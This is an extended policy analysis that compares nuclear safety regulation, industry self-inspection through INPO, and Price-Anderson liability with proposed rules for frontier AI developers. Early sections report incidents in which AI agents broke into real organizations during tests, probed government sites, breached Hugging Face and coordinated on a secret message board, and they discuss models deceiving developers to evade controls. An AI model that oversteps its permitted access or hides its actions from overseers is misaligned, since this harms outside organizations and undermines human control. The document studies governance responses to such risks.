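Other incidents followed. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

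### Would the reporting rules have covered it?

California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also covers unreleased models. But an incident must fit one of a few categories, and most require physical injury or a catastrophe. Jefferson Public Radio describes a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the breach of Hugging Face caused far less harm than that.

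One other category might apply, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exception seems not to apply, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether the agents' secret message board was deception.

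In November Governor Newsom's expert panel proposed cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and requiring reports of more kinds of incidents. Covering more incidents would matter more than shortening the deadline. OpenAI went public within a day of tracing the attack to its agents, so it would have met either deadline. The delay came earlier, before the company knew what its agents had done. A reporting rule would work better if companies also had to keep records of their agents' actions and check them quickly after an attack those agents might have carried out. The panel also proposed extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, which would help people in Kelly's position.

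The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the breach, partly because it excludes structured tests. Excluding them makes sense because companies deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, sometimes thousands of times a day, and a regulator who received every result would be as overwhelmed as the NRC was in the 1970s. But the exclusion should end once a model reaches a real system outside the test, just as a nuclear plant's owner must report an otherwise reportable event even if it began during a planned test.

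The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require every developer above its computing threshold to report safety incidents, even one that had not yet released its model. Whether the breach would have to be reported depends on how serious an incident must be to count. According to Broadband Breakfast, that version would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties in incident reporting, which might have prevented California from adopting the 48-hour deadline. In November Representative Trahan proposed a version that would keep more protective state laws.

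A better rule would follow the NRC in requiring reports of events that could have caused harm. A company would have to report whenever a model got past a barrier meant to contain it, whether or not anyone was hurt or the model was on sale. The regulator could set a short deadline for a first warning and allow more time for a full explanation, as the NRC does.

### Does reform have to wait for a disaster?

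People who want early AI regulation often fear that Congress will act only after a catastrophe, and what happened after a valve stuck at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977 supports that fear. The NRC, the plant's owner and the manufacturer all knew about the valve, but none of them fixed the problem at other plants until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The Browns Ferry fire, however, led to a national fire rule without a meltdown or a harmful release of radiation, and Three Mile Island transformed the NRC although it probably harmed nobody's health. Both events frightened the public in a way that 20 minutes of trouble at Davis-Besse could not. The regulatory response seems to have depended less on how close an event came to disaster than on how alarming it looked. Precursor scores can partly correct for this, but only if someone with authority is required to respond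 to them.

After Browns Ferry and Fukushima, the NRC could also order changes under laws that Congress had already passed. AI regulators still lack that authority. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act reacted quickly to the Hugging Face breach, but Congress had not passed their bill by early December. The AI companies acted sooner. OpenAI paused some of its training, began writing safety cases and let in outside evaluators. These steps were voluntary, though, and OpenAI could abandon them once the breach is no longer in the news.

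Reforms made after an incident can also focus too narrowly on preventing a repeat of it. Regulators spent years on large pipe breaks, and in 1979 a small leak caught the NRC unprepared. Rules written in response to the Hugging Face breach would naturally focus on agents that hack their way out of tests, and would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. An AI regulator would be more effective if it collected reports on every kind of dangerous failure and had the power to write new rules when a pattern appeared.

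## The industry inspecting itself

The American nuclear industry also inspects its own plants. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects and grades every nuclear plant in the country. The Kemeny Commission had told the industry that it must "set and police its own standards of excellence." INPO has no legal power over its members, but most take its grades very seriously. In 2026 two professors proposed that AI companies set up a similar organization.

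### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO closely to learn whether oil companies could copy it. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, describes inspection teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO employees, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other plants for that one inspection, and none could work for the utility that owned the inspected plant.

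INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its findings. The team also watched operators handle simulated accidents. INPO discouraged box-ticking, so its teams looked at how people worked, including whether a plant learned from failures elsewhere.

Only the utility's chief executive and the plant's managers see the inspection results, and they have to explain how they will fix each problem. If a finding could help other plants, INPO posts it on a private website without naming the plant. INPO also accredits each utility's training programs. A warning like Bert Dunn's in 1978 would now have a much better chance of reaching operators at other plants.

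INPO also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says INPO collects data on equipment, power output and mishaps. A utility can use the data to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Each year it invites the chief executives to a conference, where INPO's president tells them every plant's grade in a private room. According to the oil spill commission, about 40 percent of plants got a 1, and only 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

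Plants with better INPO grades also pay lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry-owned company that insures their property. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and it might lose its insurance. No utility had tried this by 2011.

INPO can hire people who understand nuclear plants because it pays what the industry pays. In 2010 it had about 400 employees, including those on loan, and a budget of $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each American reactor.

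### Why utilities accept it

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's first years, Joseph Rees attributed the organization's influence partly to the utilities' shared vulnerability after Three Mile Island. The public did not distinguish between good and bad nuclear companies, so an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Well-run utilities therefore had a selfish reason to make badly run ones improve.

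Utilities also had little to lose by helping a weak one. Most were regulated monopolies with their own territories, so an Illinois utility could send an engineer to show staff at a Pennsylvania plant a better way to maintain their pumps without losing any customers.

The NRC also gave utilities a reason to heed INPO. A utility that ignored its peers risked an NRC order, and the whole industry knew that the NRC would probably write more rules if self-inspection failed. The blogger Devanney adds that plant owners have a financial reason too, because federal law makes them share the cost of one another's worst accidents.

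Rees found that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself." After the accident, utilities had a reason to cooperate and, in INPO, a way to do it.

### Peach Bottom

The best test of INPO's power came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and owned jointly with three other utilities. INPO and the NRC both saw trouble there years before the NRC closed it:

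| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds clear signs of decline and tells the company's top two executives | |
| June 1985 | | An inspector sees an operator apparently asleep |
| January 1986 | Gives the plant a 5, the worst grade | |
| June 1986 | | Fines the company $200,000 and criticizes its management |
| November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | The chairman meets privately with the chief executive |
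| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Finds many of the same problems and gives the plant another 5 | Commissioners reject the company's explanation |
| January 1988 | Writes to the company's board | |

In January 1986, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive, James Everett, that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low." He met Everett privately that April after operators made mistakes with the control rods. The company drew up improvement plans but was slow to change how managers supervised the control room.

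In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional, and put one on each shift. The operators resented them. The engineers saw people sleeping and told the company's managers. When the managers did not fix the problem, the engineers went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, a week after receiving new reports of sleeping operators, the NRC ordered the shutdown.

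The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the order, but the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators, as does INPO's own account. The difference matters because INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years, yet six engineers with no official role in safety oversight showed how bad conditions were. The company's own investigation found that nearly every control room operator had allegedly slept or been inattentive at some point. Some had played video games or fought with rubber bands.

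The company's first recovery plan, in August 1987, put most of the blame on the plant. Pate told a committee of the board that month that the company's basic approach had not changed. In September the NRC's commissioners heard the company's case, and their chairman, Lando Zech, said the plant would not restart soon. An NRC spokesman called Zech's remarks "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give," according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The company announced a reorganization in October. When INPO's team presented more problems that month, Everett asked, in effect, whether the team realized the company had just reorganized.

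Pate then wrote a 12-page letter to the board, dated January 11, 1988, which is now in the NRC's files. He called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation," but he blamed senior management for allowing it. The company had removed shift supervisors and the plant manager, but apparently nobody at headquarters had lost a job. Pate thought the same managers in new positions were unlikely to change much. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

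The company's president, John Austin, resigned on February 3, according to the activist group TMIA. NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988) records that on March 7 the company named Joseph Paquette to succeed him and announced that Everett would retire in April. The company also hired Corbin McNeill from another utility to run its nuclear plants. The new managers submitted a revised plan in April, and the NRC approved a restart a year later.

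The shutdown order did the most to change the company's behavior because it made ignoring the problem very expensive. Replacement electricity cost about $5 million a month by October 1987, and TMIA, citing local newspapers, puts the shutdown's total cost at about $250 million. The 1986 fine equaled the cost of little more than a day of replacement electricity. The NRC had also fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 without much effect. The NRC's $1.25 million fine in August 1988 was a record, but Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that the company decided not to contest it, and by then the company's top executives had already left.

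INPO's letter probably did more to remove those executives. The NRC had criticized them publicly in September, and they were still in charge in January. Pate gave the board an expert opinion it could not easily dismiss as a regulator's hostility, along with a dated list of warnings that management had received. But he had told a committee of the board much the same thing in August, and the board acted only after the plant had sat idle for five more months. In April, Paquette himself told the NRC that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

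The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) failed on its own to get the Peach Bottom nuclear plant shut down promptly. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill reported in 2011 that a grade of 5 from INPO triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom got a 5 in January 1986 and ran for almost 15 more months. Insurance did not stop the plant either. Its operator, Philadelphia Electric, had directed INPO since late 1984 to send every evaluation to the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which should therefore have known how bad the plant was.

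### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants became much more reliable in INPO's first two decades. In the early 1980s they produced a little under 60 percent of the electricity they could have, and by the early 2000s about 90 percent. The oil spill commission also found far fewer emergency shutdowns, and credited INPO with part of the improvement. Operators of a plant that rarely breaks down face fewer crises in which they could make a mistake. But a plant can run reliably without being safe, as Davis-Besse did while acid ate through its reactor's lid.

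INPO cannot take all the credit, since the NRC became much stricter over the same years. Longstreth and colleagues describe the NRC's shift in 1987 toward having inspectors watch how a plant ran instead of mainly checking its paperwork, which is close to INPO's own method. Utilities also gained experience, shortened their refueling stops and closed some of their worst reactors. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so a day of lost output cost some owners more than before.

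Nobody can compare plants inside INPO with plants outside it because, by INPO's account, every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously. Without that comparison, Peach Bottom is useful evidence because it shows step by step what INPO's pressure could and could not achieve.

### What INPO cannot do

INPO's secrecy helps inspectors get honest answers, but it also means that a family living near a plant rated 4 cannot learn the rating from INPO. In September 1988, Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to hand over their files on Peach Bottom. The company appealed, and the state got access only through an agreement in February 1989, according to TMIA. INPO now tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, which reduces the danger of secrecy but does not eliminate it.

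INPO also depends on a regulator that companies fear. In December 1987 Philadelphia Electric at first refused to show INPO its internal investigation of the sleeping operators, and Pate had to argue with the company's president to get access. The NRC could have demanded the papers. The oil spill commission gives a more extreme example from finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed."

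The utilities pay for INPO, and its board, made up mainly of their chief executives, approves its budget. The Union of Concerned Scientists has therefore questioned whether INPO can be impartial. The Peach Bottom case shows that INPO can criticize one company very harshly, but it might find it harder to criticize a practice that saves money at every plant.

The nuclear operators' own inspection body could stop covering the whole industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. If one of them has an accident, the public may blame all nuclear power, including utilities that have submitted to inspections for decades.

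INPO has a global counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which plant owners founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster. WANO sends teams from one country to review plants in another, and even Soviet operators joined. But no global regulator backs it. Tokyo Electric, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a WANO member when the accident happened there in 2011. Japan now also has a self-regulatory body, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, which works with INPO, according to INPO's *Our Partners*.

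### Proposals for an AI version

David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, proposed an AI counterpart to INPO in the Los Angeles Times on September 23, 2026. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows it well but is hardly neutral. He separates two jobs that people often group together as regulation. INPO does the first, learning about new risks and spreading what works. The second is imposing rules and punishing companies that break them, which he thinks AI companies and the Trump administration fear too much to accept.

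Victor wants a few large American companies to start a consortium and admit others later. He expects the companies to resist lending key employees to inspect a rival, so he would staff the consortium with well-paid engineers who care about AI safety. He thinks the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised would do work similar to that of INPO's teams but would not be independent enough.

Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath makes a similar case in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He proposes that companies evaluate one another's frontier models before release, share safety information securely and agree on limits for certain capabilities. Outside auditors would check compliance, and the government would act as a "background enforcer." In the FINRA-style plan, by contrast, a central body rather than rival companies would test models. Bhardwaj admits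 that companies could use his system to slow down competitors or avoid binding rules.

AI companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safety plans, and it helps fund safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement resembles INPO's private website, but it doesn't provide for peer inspections, grades or reports to a regulator. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager looked at aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary bodies could make good use of AI companies' expertise. They also wanted more scrutiny of these bodies as governments come to rely on them.

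### Whether AI companies would police one another

One AI company's failure hurts the others only to a limited extent. A catastrophe could turn the public against all of them, and Bhardwaj points out that support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. But after a smaller failure, customers can switch to a competitor, as they could to OpenAI when the government restricted Anthropic's best models in June. Victor doubts that any AI incident so far has been serious enough to make companies build a real system of self-regulation. They might build one only after a disaster, as nuclear utilities did.

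Competition is a bigger obstacle. A utility gave up almost nothing by explaining how it trained its operators, but an AI company's methods for training models are a large part of what makes its product better than its rivals'. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things useful to Google. Competition need not rule out cooperation entirely, since INPO survived when many of its members began competing in electricity markets in the 1990s. But those companies all sold the same electricity, and INPO was well established by then.

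Safety failures are easier to share than training methods. A company could report how a model got out of its sandbox without revealing how it trained the model. INPO removes the plant's name from its reports, but this would offer little protection in AI, because with about five frontier companies everyone would guess whose model it was. With so few members, each company would also soon be inspected by a rival it had just graded, so they might all agree to grade one another leniently. Permanent inspectors, as Victor suggests, would reduce this problem and help protect trade secrets.

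Some of the most important AI companies might never join an industry inspection group. Chinese developers compete with American ones, and developers in several countries publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. If American companies slow down to fix a problem that their peers have found, a rival outside the group can take their customers. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is an encouraging precedent because its members cooperated across the Cold War divide, but Soviet and American nuclear plants were not competing for customers.

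Members of an AI consortium would also need a reason to stay. In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram use the history of New York's banks to argue that an industry can protect its shared reputation if it has effective sanctions and can exclude companies. A utility that INPO rejected could lose its property insurance. An AI company that left a consortium today would probably lose only some goodwill, and it could keep releasing models.

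Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making certain agreements, would limit what an AI industry safety group could do. Sharing reports of failures should be fairly easy to defend. An agreement to delay new models or hold back a capability would be much riskier, because it could look like rivals restricting what customers can buy. After Deepwater Horizon, oil executives similarly wanted assurances that safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. Congress could protect specific safety activities from such claims and have a government official attend the group's meetings.

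The most serious gap is the lack of a regulator, which Congress can address. Victor himself thinks the government has lost its ability to step in credibly. At Peach Bottom, a company with the worst possible grade from its peers changed its leadership only after the NRC closed the plant. The oil spill commission suggested that the government could require companies to join a safety institute before they drilled in federal waters. Congress could similarly make membership a condition of an AI license, and require the institute to tell the regulator about any serious danger that a company has failed to fix.

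The institute should also be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The oil spill commission warned against housing one inside the American Petroleum Institute, which had a long record of opposing safety rules. In 2011 the oil industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety there anyway.

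## Liability and insurance

Plants with good INPO grades pay less for property insurance, but insurance mattered to the nuclear industry long before INPO existed. In the 1950s utilities would not build reactors until someone agreed to cover the cost of a disaster. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the industry has to pay after an accident and ensures that money is available up to that limit. Several researchers want a similar law for AI. However, the nuclear scheme now spreads the cost of an accident over 95 reactors, while an AI scheme could spread it over only about five frontier companies.

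### Why utilities and insurers held back

The AEC's 1957 accident study, known as WASH-740, considered a large release of radioactivity 30 miles upwind of a major city. According to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, it estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The study did not properly calculate how likely such an accident was.

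Private insurers would cover only $60 million, less than 1 percent of the potential damage from a major reactor accident. Liability for the rest could have bankrupted a utility that built a reactor. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress recognized that this risk would make insurance prohibitively expensive and hold back nuclear power.

A draft NRC report to Congress, which Hanson (2021) approved in *SECY-21-0072*, attributes insurers' caution to the size of the possible loss, the difficulty of predicting it, the small number of reactors and the small amount of premium income. A car insurer has millions of customers and decades of crash records, whereas a nuclear insurer in 1957 had a few customers, no record of accidents and could face one claim larger than all the premiums it would ever collect. Insurers therefore formed pools, in which each company took a small share of the risk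 from every reactor.

WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says the AEC used WASH-740 to lobby for the Price-Anderson Act. The study may also have done the AEC lasting harm. Time magazine later judged that its figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. WASH-740 estimated the damage an accident could do but not how likely one was, so it alarmed utilities and the public without helping them judge whether the risk was worth taking.

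### The 1957 bargain and how it changed

The original Act required a plant's owner to buy $60 million of private insurance, committed the government to pay up to another $500 million, and capped total liability at $560 million. That cap was 8 percent of the property damage estimated in WASH-740.

In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims to collect compensation. If the regulator declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," the owner must waive most of its legal defenses, including that it was not at fault. Victims still have to show that the accident caused their injuries. The NRC decided not to make this declaration for Three Mile Island because too little radiation had escaped.

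In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money for nuclear accident claims with the industry's. After a large accident, every reactor owner would pay a charge called a retrospective premium. By November 1982, private insurance covered $160 million and the owners of 80 reactors could be charged up to $5 million per reactor, which together matched the old liability cap of $560 million. The government then stopped guaranteeing payment for accidents at large reactors. Reactors under 100 megawatts still have the old cap and a federal guarantee of up to $500 million.

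Congress has renewed the Price-Anderson Act several times. In 2021 the NRC recommended an extension of only 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

### Who would pay for a $30 billion accident

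NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts in force in 2025. Each site has a $500 million policy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. Each owner then owes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent if the claims may exceed the first two layers. If an accident did $30 billion of damage to the public, the bill would fall as follows:

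| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own policy | Private insurers | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of 95 reactors, at $158 million each | $15.01 billion | $15.51 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, at $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.26 billion |
| Everything else | Nobody, unless Congress acts | $13.74 billion | $30.00 billion |

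The company that caused the accident would pay the same charge per reactor as every other reactor owner. If it owned one reactor, it would owe about $166 million, roughly half a percent of the damage. A company with 20 reactors would owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

The money would also arrive slowly. The American Nuclear Society notes that owners pay the second layer in annual installments. When the maximum was $121 million per reactor, the NRC could collect no more than $19 million a year from each, so full payment would have taken more than six years. If the yearly limit is still the same share of the maximum, all the owners together would now pay about $2.3 billion a year. A federal court has to approve a plan for dividing the money before payments exceed 15 percent of the fund.

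Congress has promised to consider more help for victims if damage exceeds the cap, but it has not promised a particular amount. The damage above the cap could be far larger than in this example. The draft that Hanson approved estimates the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion, about 12 times the American cap.

### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

The insurers at Three Mile Island were ready to help by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use. Families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages.

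Altogether they paid about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claims and $29 million to expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The total was less than half the first layer, so owners never had to pay a retrospective premium. The record supports the claim that the Act can get modest sums to people quickly, but nobody has yet tried to collect billions of dollars from the industry.

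### Whether the cap is a subsidy

The cap relieves owners of part of the cost of the worst accidents, and critics see this as a subsidy that makes owners less careful. Suppose a reactor had a $200 billion accident on average once in 100,000 years. About $184 billion of the damage would fall above the cap, so the owner would escape an average cost of $1.84 million a year. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million. If the accident were ten times less likely, the subsidy would be ten times smaller, so disagreement about its size is mostly about the accident rate.

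The government's own guarantee did not reward safety either, because the fee owners paid for it was based on a plant's power output. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that an owner could reduce this fee only by building a smaller plant.

Defenders reply that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Without the Act, a $30 billion accident might bankrupt the owner and leave victims with whatever its assets would fetch. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court cannot make it pay. The capped fund should be compared with what victims could collect without it, and for a small utility the fund is probably much larger.

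Defenders also claim that sharing accident costs made owners watch one another. An essay by aashishreddy gives this as one reason utilities founded INPO. The dates count against that explanation, because Congress created the shared charge in 1975 and utilities founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident. The prospect of paying $5 million per reactor had not made them inspect each other's plants. Today's charge is more than 30 times larger and may matter more, but the accident and the threat of stricter regulation clearly came first.

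Reactor owners also have a strong reason to be careful apart from liability, because an accident can destroy the plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for liability. An AI developer may not face a similar loss. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the model would still work afterward. Liability would then have to do more to encourage caution in AI than it did for reactors.

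### Proposals to copy Price-Anderson

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, makes the most direct case for copying the nuclear scheme. Frontier developers would have to insure themselves against "Critical AI Occurrences," meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Their liability would be:

- **strict**, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless;
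- **exclusive**, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a business that used the model;
- **limited**, with a cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets.

Trout expects compulsory insurance to correct a bias in the market, where the companies that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Premiums would make them pay now for a distant risk. He also expects insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers did. A single pool has no competitors to undercut it, so it can afford to inspect its customers and fund safety research that benefits all of them.

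In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout narrows the proposal. He would require insurance only for catastrophes, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already punish smaller failures. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. He prefers a mutual insurer, which the developers would own together. This would give each developer a stake in the others' safety, but also a shared interest in low premiums.

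*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) would make developers liable for harm by people who misuse their models, and would offer the liability cap only to developers with certified safety practices. That condition is an improvement on the nuclear cap, which gives every licensed owner the same protection. But it depends on someone being able to tell whether a developer's practices are safe, which is difficult when companies disclose so little about their testing.

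### Disasters too large to insure

No insurer could pay for a disaster that killed much of the population, and suing afterward might be impossible. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts impose punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer had been running a much larger risk. Suppose an escaped model did $10 million of damage, and the court found that the same conduct had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $100 million, so the developer would pay $110 million in total.

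This would make companies take near misses seriously, which fines and reporting rules often fail to do. Trout objects that it would be a new use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one jury estimated 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, the first would award $1 billion in punitive damages and the second $10 million for the same accident.

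Trout proposes that the government insure these risks and charge developers a fee before each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would answer a survey on the chance of various disasters. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to do so.

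The fees would help fund safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, squared. A project would get $25 million if five companies gave $1 million each, but only $5 million if one company gave the whole $5 million.

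The research fund is the more practical half of this plan. Even if the survey gets honest answers from experts, their guesses about an unprecedented disaster can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the fee would be wrong by as much.

### Proposals that change only the liability

Other proposals would change who is liable without creating an insurance scheme. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, as the law already does for blasting and other unusually dangerous activities. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis 2026) would treat models as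 products and let courts hold several companies in the supply chain responsible for a victim's entire loss.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite deal, in which developers certified by a government-supervised private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would encourage developers to join, but Price-Anderson at least gives victims a fund in exchange for limiting their claims. Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, the ordinary negligence rule, under which a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. That rule is easier on careful developers, but victims have to show what reasonable care would have been in a field with few settled standards.

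### Proving that the model caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a victim still has to prove causation. That is fairly simple when a reactor releases radiation and officials evacuate a town, but hard when someone develops cancer years later. With AI, causation could be hard to prove even soon after the harm. If someone made a biological weapon using two companies' models, a textbook and help from a friend, each company would argue that its model added little.

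Price-Anderson covers a nuclear accident even if a saboteur caused it, because the radiation still came from the plant. For criminal misuse of AI, a law would have to say how much help from a model makes its developer responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Congress could reduce them by requiring developers to keep records of dangerous requests, and by having courts presume that a model contributed if the records are missing. Neither measure would help with an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer.

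### Setting a price without loss data

Nuclear insurers managed to offer coverage without loss data, which is the best reason to think that AI insurers can too. They relied on engineering inspections and set aside part of each premium to refund if losses stayed low. An AI insurer could easily copy the refunds, but the inspections are harder to copy because reactors change little from year to year, while AI agents change quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims are of little use for predicting next year's.

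One proposal is for insurers to use frequently updated tests of a system's performance in place of past claims. This seems workable for common failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, because an insurer can run the agent thousands of times and count the mistakes. It is much less convincing for catastrophes, because no test can show how often a model will help cause one.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on older criteria for what insurers can cover, including whether losses happen by chance and whether they have an upper limit. AI catastrophes fit both criteria poorly. Losses can also hit many customers at once. Trout and Koyejo's group found that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

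### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

If five AI developers shared a second layer of $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. That is about 19 times the charge for one reactor, but close to what an owner of 20 reactors already owes. The largest developers could probably afford it, since it is small compared with the roughly $400 billion a year that Trout and colleagues expect technology companies to spend on AI infrastructure.

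The $15 billion fund would cover only 0.15 percent of the losses from an engineered pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. Trout and his coauthors put the health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. In discussing where to set the cap, Trout has used a figure of $200 billion. A fund of that size would cost each developer $40 billion and still cover only 2 percent of the losses.

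Relying on payments after the disaster is also riskier with so few companies. If the company responsible went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each instead of $3 billion. Utilities can usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, but AI companies might lose their customers and investors when the payments were due, or the government might shut down all their models because of a shared flaw. Congress could avoid this by making developers pay into a fund in advance, although that would tie up money they would rather spend on computers.

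*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that the industry share any damages the responsible company cannot pay, so that developers monitor one another. Having only five companies helps, because each would have a large stake in the others' behavior. But monitoring would require access to rivals' internal information, which raises the same problems as an AI version of INPO.

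### What insurers and lawmakers have done

Insurers have barely started to deal with AI catastrophes. As of March 2026, more than 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents came from older policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it, according to Trout and colleagues. Some insurers had begun excluding AI from these policies, and a few offered separate AI coverage on inconsistent terms. Trout and colleagues think an ordinary business could get billions of dollars in coverage by 2030. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in the market's growth, but he and his coauthors also say that private insurers could not cover the largest disasters.

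An abrupt withdrawal by insurers could also do damage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted large building projects until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues want the government to prepare a guarantee for AI before a disaster instead of improvising one afterward. They also suggest that the government give insurers summary results from its classified tests of models, which would provide information no private tester could collect.

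Lawmakers had done less. As of early December 2026, no federal law required AI developers to insure against a catastrophe, and the Future of Life Institute's template bills have no force until a state adopts them. California's advisers on AI policy raised insurance as an option in a 2025 draft report. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, responded that insurance would probably not work without liability, because a developer that cannot be held liable has little reason to buy it.

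## What nuclear regulation cost and what it achieved

In June 2026 Blake Scholl, the founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, objected to Representative Khanna's call for an AI version of the NRC. He said that the NRC had stopped nuclear power in the United States and that a similar commission would do the same to AI.

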